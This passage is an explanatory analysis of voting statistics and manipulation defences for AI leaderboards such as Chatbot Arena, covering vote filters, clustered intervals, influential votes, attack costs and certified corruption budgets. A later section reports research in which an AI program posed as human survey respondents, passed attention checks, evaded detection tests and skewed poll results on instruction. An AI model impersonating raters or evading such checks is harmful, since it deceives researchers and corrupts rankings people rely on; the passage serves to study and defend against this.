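| 1,620 (a tenth of honest votes also removed) | 60% | 70 ± 17.3 | 4.1 |
| 1,440 (a fifth of honest votes also removed) | 60% | 70 ± 18.3 | 3.8 |

Removing only the random votes widens the interval by 6% but increases the gap between the models by 11%, so the models are better separated. A wider interval after filtering therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filter did harm. The ratio in the last column is a better guide because it compares the size of the gap with its uncertainty.

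The unfiltered interval runs from 48 to 79 points, which includes the honest gap of 70. But with ten times as many votes and the same share of random ones, it would run from 58 to 68 and miss the honest gap.

### How many honest votes a filter can afford to lose

The filter in the third row of the table removes every random vote but does no better than no filter, because it also wrongly removes 10% of the honest votes, and 10% of the votes in the data are random. In general, when models are nearly equal, a filter that removes every random vote does no better than no filter if the share of honest votes it removes equals the share of random votes in the data.

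For such models *p*(1 − *p*) is always close to a quarter, so the ratio in the last column is proportional to the lead times √*n*. Random votes multiply the lead by 1 − ε. To get the same ratio from honest votes alone, a site would need only

*n*(1 − ε)²

of them. By this measure, 2,000 votes of which 10% are random are worth 1,620 clean ones. A filter that removes every random vote and a share *f* of the honest ones leaves

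*n*(1 − ε)(1 − *f*)

clean votes. This is more than *n*(1 − ε)² only if

*f* < ε

Filtering can help only a little when random votes are rare. If 3% of votes are random, a perfect filter improves the separation between two close models about as much as collecting 3% more votes would. A filter that discards more than 3% of the honest votes makes the separation worse.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

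- The two models are close in strength and meet each other directly.
- The bad votes are coin tosses that favour neither model.
- All votes are independent, including those from the same rater.
- The filter removes honest votes without regard to which model won.

Real filters also miss some random votes. If a filter catches a share *c* of them, it improves separation only if

*f*(1 + ε − *f*) < *c*ε

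For small shares, this is roughly *f* < *c*ε, so a filter that catches half of the random votes can remove at most about the same number of honest ones.

In LMSYS's trial, the strict setting caught 52% of bad raters and wrongly flagged 4% of good ones, while the loose setting caught 84% and wrongly flagged 32%. If flagged raters vote as often as everyone else and their bad votes are random, the strict setting improves separation only when more than 8% of votes are random, and the loose setting only when more than 42% are. On a site where 2% of votes are random, the strict setting would reduce separation about as much as losing 3% of the votes, and the loose setting about as much as losing 31%. These rough figures suggest that a volunteer site with few random clickers can easily filter too much.

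A site may still want to filter beyond this point if it cares about the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, since losing honest votes evenly doesn't distort the gaps. Partisan votes may be another reason to filter further. If 2% of the votes between two equally good models come from fans of one of them, that model gets a lead of about seven points, and collecting more votes won't remove it. Removing such a bias could justify losing 5% of the honest votes.

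The last assumption, that the filter's decisions do not depend on which model the rater chose, is the easiest to violate. Suppose a filter based on agreement removes all 200 random votes and also 90 of the 1,800 honest ones, all of them for the weaker model. The better model then has 1,080 of the remaining 1,710 votes, and the gap becomes 94 ± 17 points. The models now look more clearly separated than in any earlier example, but the gap based on all 1,800 honest votes is 70 points. Better separation is therefore good evidence for a filter only if this assumption holds.

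Giving suspect votes less weight is a milder option than deleting them. Kovuru and Jannu calculate a weight for each judge from two habits: favouring the left side and voting too fast to have read both results. The weight never falls below 0.1, but judges who fail anchor items lose their votes altogether. In the worked example, keeping the 200 random votes at a tenth of their weight gives a gap of just under 70 points, almost the same as deleting them. An honest rater who gets a low weight by mistake still keeps a little influence.

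### When filtering makes the interval narrower

The interval formula treats 50 votes from one person as if they came from 50 people. This is wrong if the person has a lasting preference for one model, because the 50 votes then mostly repeat the same information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard correction for related votes. If a group contains *m* votes and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the group's average is larger than for independent votes by a factor of

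1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1 and 50 votes from each rater, the factor is 5.9, so each rater's 50 votes contain about as much information as eight or nine independent votes.

A clustered interval accounts for this even when ρ is unknown. The calculation adds up how far each rater's votes depart from the fitted model, then measures how much these totals vary between raters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the method for AI tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. A group of perfectly correlated results counts as one observation, and if the results are unrelated, the interval is the same as it would be without clustering. In that paper's real examples, the correction made the standard error up to three times as large.

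Removing a few partisans can make a clustered interval much narrower. In a variant of the earlier example, the 1,800 honest votes each come from a different person, and the other 200 come from four raters with 50 votes each. Two of those raters always back the better model, and the other two always back the weaker one. The better model's overall share is 59%, the same as when the 200 votes were coin tosses, and the ordinary formula still gives 63 ± 15.5 points.

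But how the four partisans split between the two models is luck. The gap would have been 100 points if all four had backed the better model and 28 if all four had backed the weaker one. The clustered interval includes this uncertainty and is about ±39 points. Removing the four raters narrows it to ±16, even though this discards a tenth of the votes.

If a site places models at random, removing raters who always press the left button widens the confidence interval, just as removing any other random votes does.

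The choice of which votes to group also matters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* grouped Arena votes by prompt and found that the standard errors hardly changed, with a median ratio of new to old of 1.000. Visitors write their own questions, so most of these groups contain a single vote, and grouping could not change the errors much even if Arena votes were not independent. Kovuru and Jannu group by judge for this reason.

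The story comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* show how much results can depend on who the annotators are. For each comparison of two models, seven annotators rated several aspects of each of 20 pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 analyses, the votes varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories. The researchers first used a bootstrap that drew pairs of stories at random and kept the same seven annotators. GPT-5's stories beat GPT-4o's for overall preference in at least 99.9% of these samples. The result was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between annotators, so the preference might well have disappeared with another seven people.

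A clustered confidence interval needs enough raters. Kovuru and Jannu publish one only if there are more raters than models. In their example with five models and 211 votes, they would give no interval if three people had cast all the votes. Filtering can therefore also leave a small project with too few raters to estimate its uncertainty.

Most arena visitors vote only a few times, so grouping matters less for them than for paid raters with hundreds of votes. But a volunteer site can still depend heavily on its regulars. At 3D Arena, 61.6% of users cast ten votes or fewer, according to Ebert. Even if each of them cast ten, at least 59% of the site's 123,243 votes came from people who cast more.

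### Exclusion rules on real data

Buchholz and Latorre compared several exclusion rules in their 2011 study of crowdsourced speech tests. For each rule, they reported how many answers it removed, the average difference in preference between the voices, the average confidence in that difference and the number of tests with a significant result. They also excluded answers at random to control for the effect of having less data.

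Removing everyone who had failed even one anchor produced lower average confidence than removing only the answers given without playing the recordings. The break-even rule suggests that the difference comes from how many real judgements each filter discards. Nobody can compare recordings they haven't heard, so removing unplayed answers loses almost no real judgements. A worker who fails one anchor may have judged most of the other pairs properly, but the stricter filter discards all their answers.

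The researchers chose their thresholds on the same data they used to measure the improvement, so some of the gain from the tuned rules may be luck. The random control doesn't solve this problem, because nobody tuned it to the data.

A study of photo matching also had mixed results. Ba and colleagues fitted a statistical model of participants' accuracy twice, before and after removing the people their method had flagged. Participants should be more accurate on easy photos, but random answers should make this effect look smaller than it is, so removing the right people should increase the estimated effect.

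| Group | Effect of an easy task, everyone included | Effect after removing flagged people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 1.73 | 1.98 | +15% |
| Prolific | 0.82 | 0.79 | −4% |
| US airport security officers | 1.45 | 1.52 | +5% |

The effect grew most on Mechanical Turk, where most of the flagged people had also been inaccurate, and shrank slightly on Prolific, where only half had been. Among the study's smaller effects, some grew and others shrank. One would expect these changes if the filter removed many careless people from the Mechanical Turk group and few from the other two.

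*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) added bad raters to real data instead of removing them. The data came from people who compared pages of search results from two systems, and the added raters always chose the left page. The better system's score became unstable under every scoring method except FactorBT, which includes a term for irrelevant influences such as position. This suggests that a good enough model of the bias can partly replace filtering. The researchers also tried a mixture in which half of the added raters always chose left and the other half always favoured results from Yandex, a Russian search engine, but they concluded that this case needed further study.

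### Random votes added to Chatbot Arena data

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which 10% random votes moved two of three models by five places, used a public set of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They treated the original votes as correct and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random labels. The three models ranked as follows:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
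|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

The rank changes don't follow a clear pattern. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but was five places above its original rank with 10%, while Mistral-7b fell. Random votes should mainly pull scores together, which would not by itself move one mid-ranked model up and another down. Chance in the choice of labels is a more likely explanation.

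A rough calculation supports this. Zhao and colleagues note that the three models together appear in less than 10% of the votes, or fewer than about 1,900 votes each on average. Replacing a tenth of 1,900 votes with random ones typically moves a model's score by three or four points, which could easily be several places in the middle of a 64-model table. But a score based on 1,900 votes already has a standard error of about eight points, so a new sample of entirely honest votes would typically move the model more than the random votes did.

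The five-place moves are real, but they reflect how uncertain these ranks were from the start more than the harm from careless raters. The experiment also covers only three models, and the published table has one rank for each share of random votes, with no range over repeated draws. An average over a few hundred draws would separate the steady effect of random votes from the luck of a single draw.

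Zhao and colleagues suggest finding careless raters afterwards by comparing how each user ranks the models overall, because people who disagree on single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person.

### A few influential votes

Some votes affect a ranking far more than others. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Checking every set would take too long, so the program estimates how much each vote contributes to the score gap between two models. It then removes the votes that contribute most to the leader's lead, refits the scores and checks whether the order has changed.

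The program uses the estimate only to choose which votes to remove, then repeats the full fit without them, so every change of order it reports is certain. It can still miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order, so a leaderboard may be even more fragile than the results show.

Surprising votes affect a model's score the most. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win puts its win total 0.05 above the expected value and a loss puts it 0.95 below. One loss therefore lowers the score about 19 times as much as one win raises it.

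Removing two of the 57,477 votes in the Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang, Shen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to review both comparisons, and it classified the votes as different from what a typical user would prefer, though the votes may still have been honest.

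Removing two votes can reverse only a tiny lead. For a model with 5,000 votes against a typical mix of opponents, removing two very surprising losses raises the score by about a third of a point. The top two models were practically tied, so almost any change to the data could have swapped their ranks.

Ranks based on confidence intervals should be less sensitive to such near-ties, because models with overlapping intervals can share first place. The researchers repeated the search on these ranks and counted any change in the group of models in first place:

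| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

On three of the five datasets, the group of models ranked first by confidence interval was harder to change than the single leader. On Search Arena the group was easier to change, because another model can join it as soon as that model's interval reaches the leader's. Interval-based ranks still have a sharp boundary, so a small change can bring a model just outside the group into it.

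MT-bench was the most stable in both columns. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this may be because it uses 80 prepared questions and expert annotators. It also has only six models, so their scores may be further apart.

#### Random and targeted removal

The same researchers also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. On Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed first in 77% of the trials, although each trial removed about 575 votes. When they removed 0.1%, the leader stayed first in 97% of the trials. On every other dataset, removing 1% at random never changed the leader.

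These results describe a different risk from the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Random votes weaken all the evidence a little, and their effect depends mainly on how many there are. Removing very few votes can change the ranking, but only if a person or rule picks the right ones. Confidence intervals cover only chance variation, so they don't protect against this kind of targeted removal.

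A filter falls somewhere between these two cases. A reading-time limit does not depend directly on which model won, so its mistaken removals should be fairly close to random. A filter based on disagreement with the crowd removes the most influential votes first, such as a vote for the 45th model over one of the top two. It could change which of two nearly equal models leads by removing a tiny fraction of the data. The share of votes removed is a poor measure of how much a filter can affect the ranking.

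After applying such a filter, a site can run the search by Huang, Shen and colleagues on the remaining votes. The search took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. If dropping a few dozen votes would reverse the order of two models, the site has little reason to present that order as settled, with or without the filter. Preventing deliberate manipulation is a separate problem, because people who forge votes can add new ones, while the search considers only votes already in the data.

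### What arenas publish about their filters

No arena seems to publish how wide its confidence intervals are with and without its filter. When Arena announced its filter for anomalous voters, it didn't say how many votes the filter removed or how the scores changed.

The closest available evidence is an entry from January 2026, in which Arena reported only minimal changes in the rankings after it began applying its filters for quality and leaked model identities more consistently across all votes. It warned that scores could move more on leaderboards with fewer votes. This is mildly reassuring about the main text ranking, but the same update fixed other problems in the data and began removing duplicate votes in the image and video arenas, so the reported changes can't be attributed to any one filter.

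In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from its converted chat sessions, which it said narrows the confidence intervals. An outsider who compares leaderboards from different months therefore sees the combined effects of new votes, new corrections and filters. Wider intervals also widen Arena's published rank spreads, because they overlap with the intervals of more models. By removing votes, a filter can make a model's rank look less certain even if its score doesn't change.

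Kovuru and Jannu's design for CoArena goes further by publishing, next to the ratings, a count of every exclusion and the number of judges whose votes carry less weight. All the numbers in their paper are illustrative, so they don't show what such a filter does in practice. Counts alone also don't show whether the excluded votes favoured particular models.

Ebert gives only one set of scores for 3D Arena, without confidence intervals. TRELLIS-3DGS ranks second on the leaderboard, two points ahead of an anonymous model called Strawberrry in third. Fitting the scores with and without the 31 flagged accounts would show whether filtering changes their order.

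## Raters who look normal to every filter

When a site refits its ranking without the raters it has flagged, the votes of dishonest raters it hasn't noticed remain. The four signals mostly detect carelessness. Raters who don't read tend to vote too fast, repeat themselves or miss easy pairs, but someone who wants a particular model to win can take their time and has no reason to miss an off-topic anchor, even if they don't recognise it as one.

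Suppose a site has 129 models and shows them all equally often. A partisan's favourite then appears in about one conversation in 65, or about twice in 130 votes. If the favourite would have won half of its comparisons anyway, only one of the partisan's 130 votes differs from an honest rater's. The only remaining check, comparison with other raters, has to detect the partisan from that one vote.

### A thousand votes on a simulated leaderboard

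Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model on Chatbot Arena. They ran the experiments offline, on a record of about 1.7 million votes. In the simulation, the dishonest voters recognised the model they wanted to help or harm 95% of the time, and did not vote when they thought it was absent. The researchers told the site's operators about the risk in August 2024 and worked with them on defences.

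Roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the ranking. Some of the results were:

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes. An attack takes many more conversations than votes because the site chooses the models. This helps the defenders, who can see and limit every conversation. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

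### What each defence adds to the cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they raise the price of manipulation, which they write as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + preparation

An action is a conversation or a vote, depending on what the site restricts. Without any defences, one free account would be enough and actions would cost almost nothing, so the main expense would be about $440 for preparation. Arena already had bot detection and prompt filters, so it was never this exposed.

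Requiring login raises the price of each account a manipulator uses. Most honest visitors can log in with an email address or social media profile they already have, while a manipulator has to obtain many. But people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous, so requiring login could also change how honest raters vote.

Rate limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 100 conversations per account, the 45,000 conversations in the first row of the table would take 450 accounts. The limit achieves little if new accounts are free, but without one, an attacker who has logged in can cast every vote from a single account. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example at the median. A limit at the median seems too strict to me as a general rule, since about half of honest users would reach it, including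 the regulars who may supply most of the votes.

Bot protection makes each action harder to automate. Arena already screened its traffic through the internet company Cloudflare, and in 2025 it was adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. A manipulator can pay a service to get past such tests, so each test adds a small cost. In the first row of the table, the manipulator would face 696 tests if the site put one before every vote and 45,000 if it put one before every conversation, but testing before every conversation would also bother honest visitors far more often.

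Rejecting or down-weighting prompts that someone has used before could make manipulation more expensive still. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost a manipulator about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 conversations. It would do little to protect models that are easy to recognise from their answers to any question.

#### Testing for malicious users

They also designed two statistical tests. The first, like Chatbot Arena's 2024 anomaly test, needs only past votes. It calculates how probable a rater's record would be if the rater were honest:

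*T* = −2 ln P(record | honest)

The site simulates many honest records and flags the rater if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as large as the rater's. This test caught simulated manipulators who voted at random whenever their target wasn't in the pair, but missed those who followed the public ranking on those pairs.

For the second test, the site adds random noise to the scores it publishes and keeps the true ones private. Honest raters judge the answers, so their votes still fit the true scores, while the votes of someone who copies the ranking fit the altered ones. The test uses the likelihood ratio

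Λ = P(record | copies the published scores) / P(record | honest)

and flags raters with a high Λ. If both probabilities are right, no other test catches more manipulators at the same rate of false flags.

The drawback is that the published ranking becomes less accurate, and a little noise isn't enough to detect copiers. Suppose model A is truly 35 points ahead of model B, and the published scores put it 35 points behind. A copier must then vote on this pair about 230 times, on average, before their record is 100 times as probable under copying as under honest voting. If A's true lead is 3.5 points and the published scores put it 3.5 points behind, that rises to about 23,000 votes. Even this smaller distortion is as large as the gap between the top two text models in mid-November 2026.

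Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no defence will stop someone with enough money, who could hire many real people to vote.

### AI systems posing as raters

A program can now pass for an attentive person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it 20 kinds of attention check, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). Its reading times were also plausible, and it declined 97.7% of the tasks that were meant to expose programs because most people can't do them, such as reciting the US Constitution.

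The program could also skew a poll towards one party without making its respondents look more partisan. One added instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of its invented respondents who preferred the Republican candidate for 2028 from 38% to 97%, but hardly changed the party affiliations they reported. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from 2024, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. A small number of such raters could likewise reverse a close lead in an arena.

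These were surveys, which differ from voting on two chatbot answers. But voting probably gives a program fewer chances to make a mistake, since it requires no personal history or written answer. An off-topic anchor is unlikely to catch a program that passes reading comprehension checks.

#### How common they are

Whether programs like this are taking many surveys is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment platform, which follows each account over time and compares it with others. They also point out that Westwood did not release the code. Their distinction is fair, although the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

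Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured the problem more directly. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that caught many agents and almost no people. The five included checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person doesn't see. They counted anyone who failed at least one of these tests as a possible AI agent.

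The last column below corrects for false flags using the method from the section on thresholds. The correction uses the 2.4% failure rate among verified people and assumes that the tests catch every agent.

| Source | Failed at least one test | Estimated share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
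| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% |

These estimates may be too high, because people at home can paste text or look up answers, which the supervised group had little chance to do. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person was also small enough to be due to chance.

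A study funded by Prolific found far fewer AI responses than Zhang and colleagues did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 from other sources. The tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

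Both studies found the most suspect responses on Mechanical Turk, but many of the apparent bots there may be people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch. Litman's team showed pictures to workers with a history of poor data, and 96% used Indian English names for the objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that suspicious accounts belonged to real people, many of whom spoke little English. In the Prolific-funded study, the flagged responses were also poor, while chatbots run for comparison did better than humans on nearly every measure. A filter that looks for bad answers is therefore more likely to catch old-fashioned bots and struggling people than a capable AI agent.

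### Checking that a rater is human

Recruitment platforms increasingly check the person as well as the answers. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie to join its Connect panel, then monitors devices, mouse movements, typing and response times. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluated matching respondents to a commercial voter file. That method would be of little use to an arena with visitors from many countries.

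Behavioural checks suit some voting tasks better than others. A paid rater who only presses one of two buttons leaves no typing to analyse. Arena visitors type their own questions, but honest ones often have good reason to paste in documents or code.

Keeping the tests secret also matters. Zhang and colleagues had independent experts build agents to evade their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know the tests, but never caught the one whose designer had full knowledge and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, while a person took 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) note in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that this is difficult in a field that publishes its methods so that others can repeat them.

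Tchernichovski and Jacoby don't find the cost of using AI reassuring either, because AI keeps getting cheaper. Cost is an even weaker protection for an arena. It deters a rater working for money, who won't spend six dollars to earn one, but people trying to move a ranking don't need to profit from each vote.

Strict identity checks also keep out honest people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among the most likely to refuse them, and a visitor who came to try a free chatbot may leave. Even a perfect check would establish only that the rater is a person, not whether that person has a favourite chatbot or is passing on an AI's choices.

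### Publishing how many bad votes a claim can withstand

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, describe a method that doesn't require finding the bad votes. Next to a claim such as "model A beats model B", the site publishes a number called the corruption tolerance. The claim is then that A beats B unless more than that many of the votes between them were corrupt. The probability that this statement is wrong is at most α, say 5%, no matter how often people check the leaderboard or how many votes a manipulator casts.

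The calculation imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every vote. Each vote changes the gambler's wealth *K* as follows:

new *K* = old *K* × (1 + λ(*W* − ½))

Here *W* is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and ½ for a tie, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B and all the votes are honest, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, a wealth of 20 is therefore good evidence that A is better.

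A forged win can multiply the wealth by 1.1 at most, so the site can work out how many forged votes it would take to explain the excess over 20:

tolerance = ln(α*K*) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The wealth grows to about 3.4 million, which is still above 20 after dividing by 1.1 as many as 126 times, so the claim withstands 126 forged votes. It would take 200 forged wins to create A's whole lead over B, but the certificate covers fewer because it also has to allow for luck. In practice, Khosravi and Huo combine 14 bet sizes because the best one depends on how far apart the models are.

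#### Forged and altered votes

A forged vote is an extra one, for example from a fake account. An altered vote replaces an honest one, and it does more damage if the manipulator can see the honest result first and change only losses. Turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by 1.22. The formula for altered votes therefore divides by

ln((1 + λ/2) / (1 − λ/2))

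and the tolerance in the example falls from 126 to 60.

The distinction between forged and altered votes matters for partisans, because a rater who reads both answers, decides that the favourite is worse and votes for it anyway has in effect altered an honest vote. Where raters might do this, the lower number is safer. In simulations with 20 altered votes between equal models, the certificate for forged votes was false 94% of the time, while the one for altered votes stayed within its 5% limit.

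#### Results on Arena votes

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Of the four pairs of models they followed over time, the well-separated pairs withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered votes, while the closest pair withstood about 200 forged votes.

They also replayed real votes with forged ones added, using three pairs of models in which the forgeries favoured the slightly worse model. With 400 forged votes cast in one burst, an ordinary confidence interval, recalculated as votes came in, almost always certified the wrong order at some point. The new certificates did so about 1% of the time.

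Claims about the whole leaderboard are harder to support because there are more chances for a false one. When Khosravi and Huo made claims about all 8,256 pairs at once, they could certify an order for only 613, about 7%. The pair of GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among them. The share is probably low partly because the method uses only direct votes between the two models in a pair, and there were about 220 of these per pair on average. A Bradley–Terry fit also uses the two models' results against other opponents.

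For the same reason, a tolerance of 2,000 doesn't mean that the leaderboard would withstand the thousand or so votes in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulation. Those votes could change a model's published score whichever opponent they involved. The certificate covers only the claim that A beats B in direct comparisons, not their places in the table.

Readers still need a rough estimate of the share of corrupt votes, because the tolerance doesn't measure it. If A wins a fraction ½ + δ of the votes, each new vote raises the tolerance by close to 2δ forged votes or δ altered ones. A seven-point lead corresponds to a δ of about 0.01, so it can never withstand more than about 2% forged votes or 1% altered ones, however many votes the site collects.

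Such a lead also takes many votes to certify. In simulations with only honest votes, a model that won 52% of them, which is a 14-point lead, needed about 4,900 votes on average before the tolerance reached even zero. Halving the lead roughly quadruples that number, so a seven-point lead would need around 20,000 direct votes between the two models.
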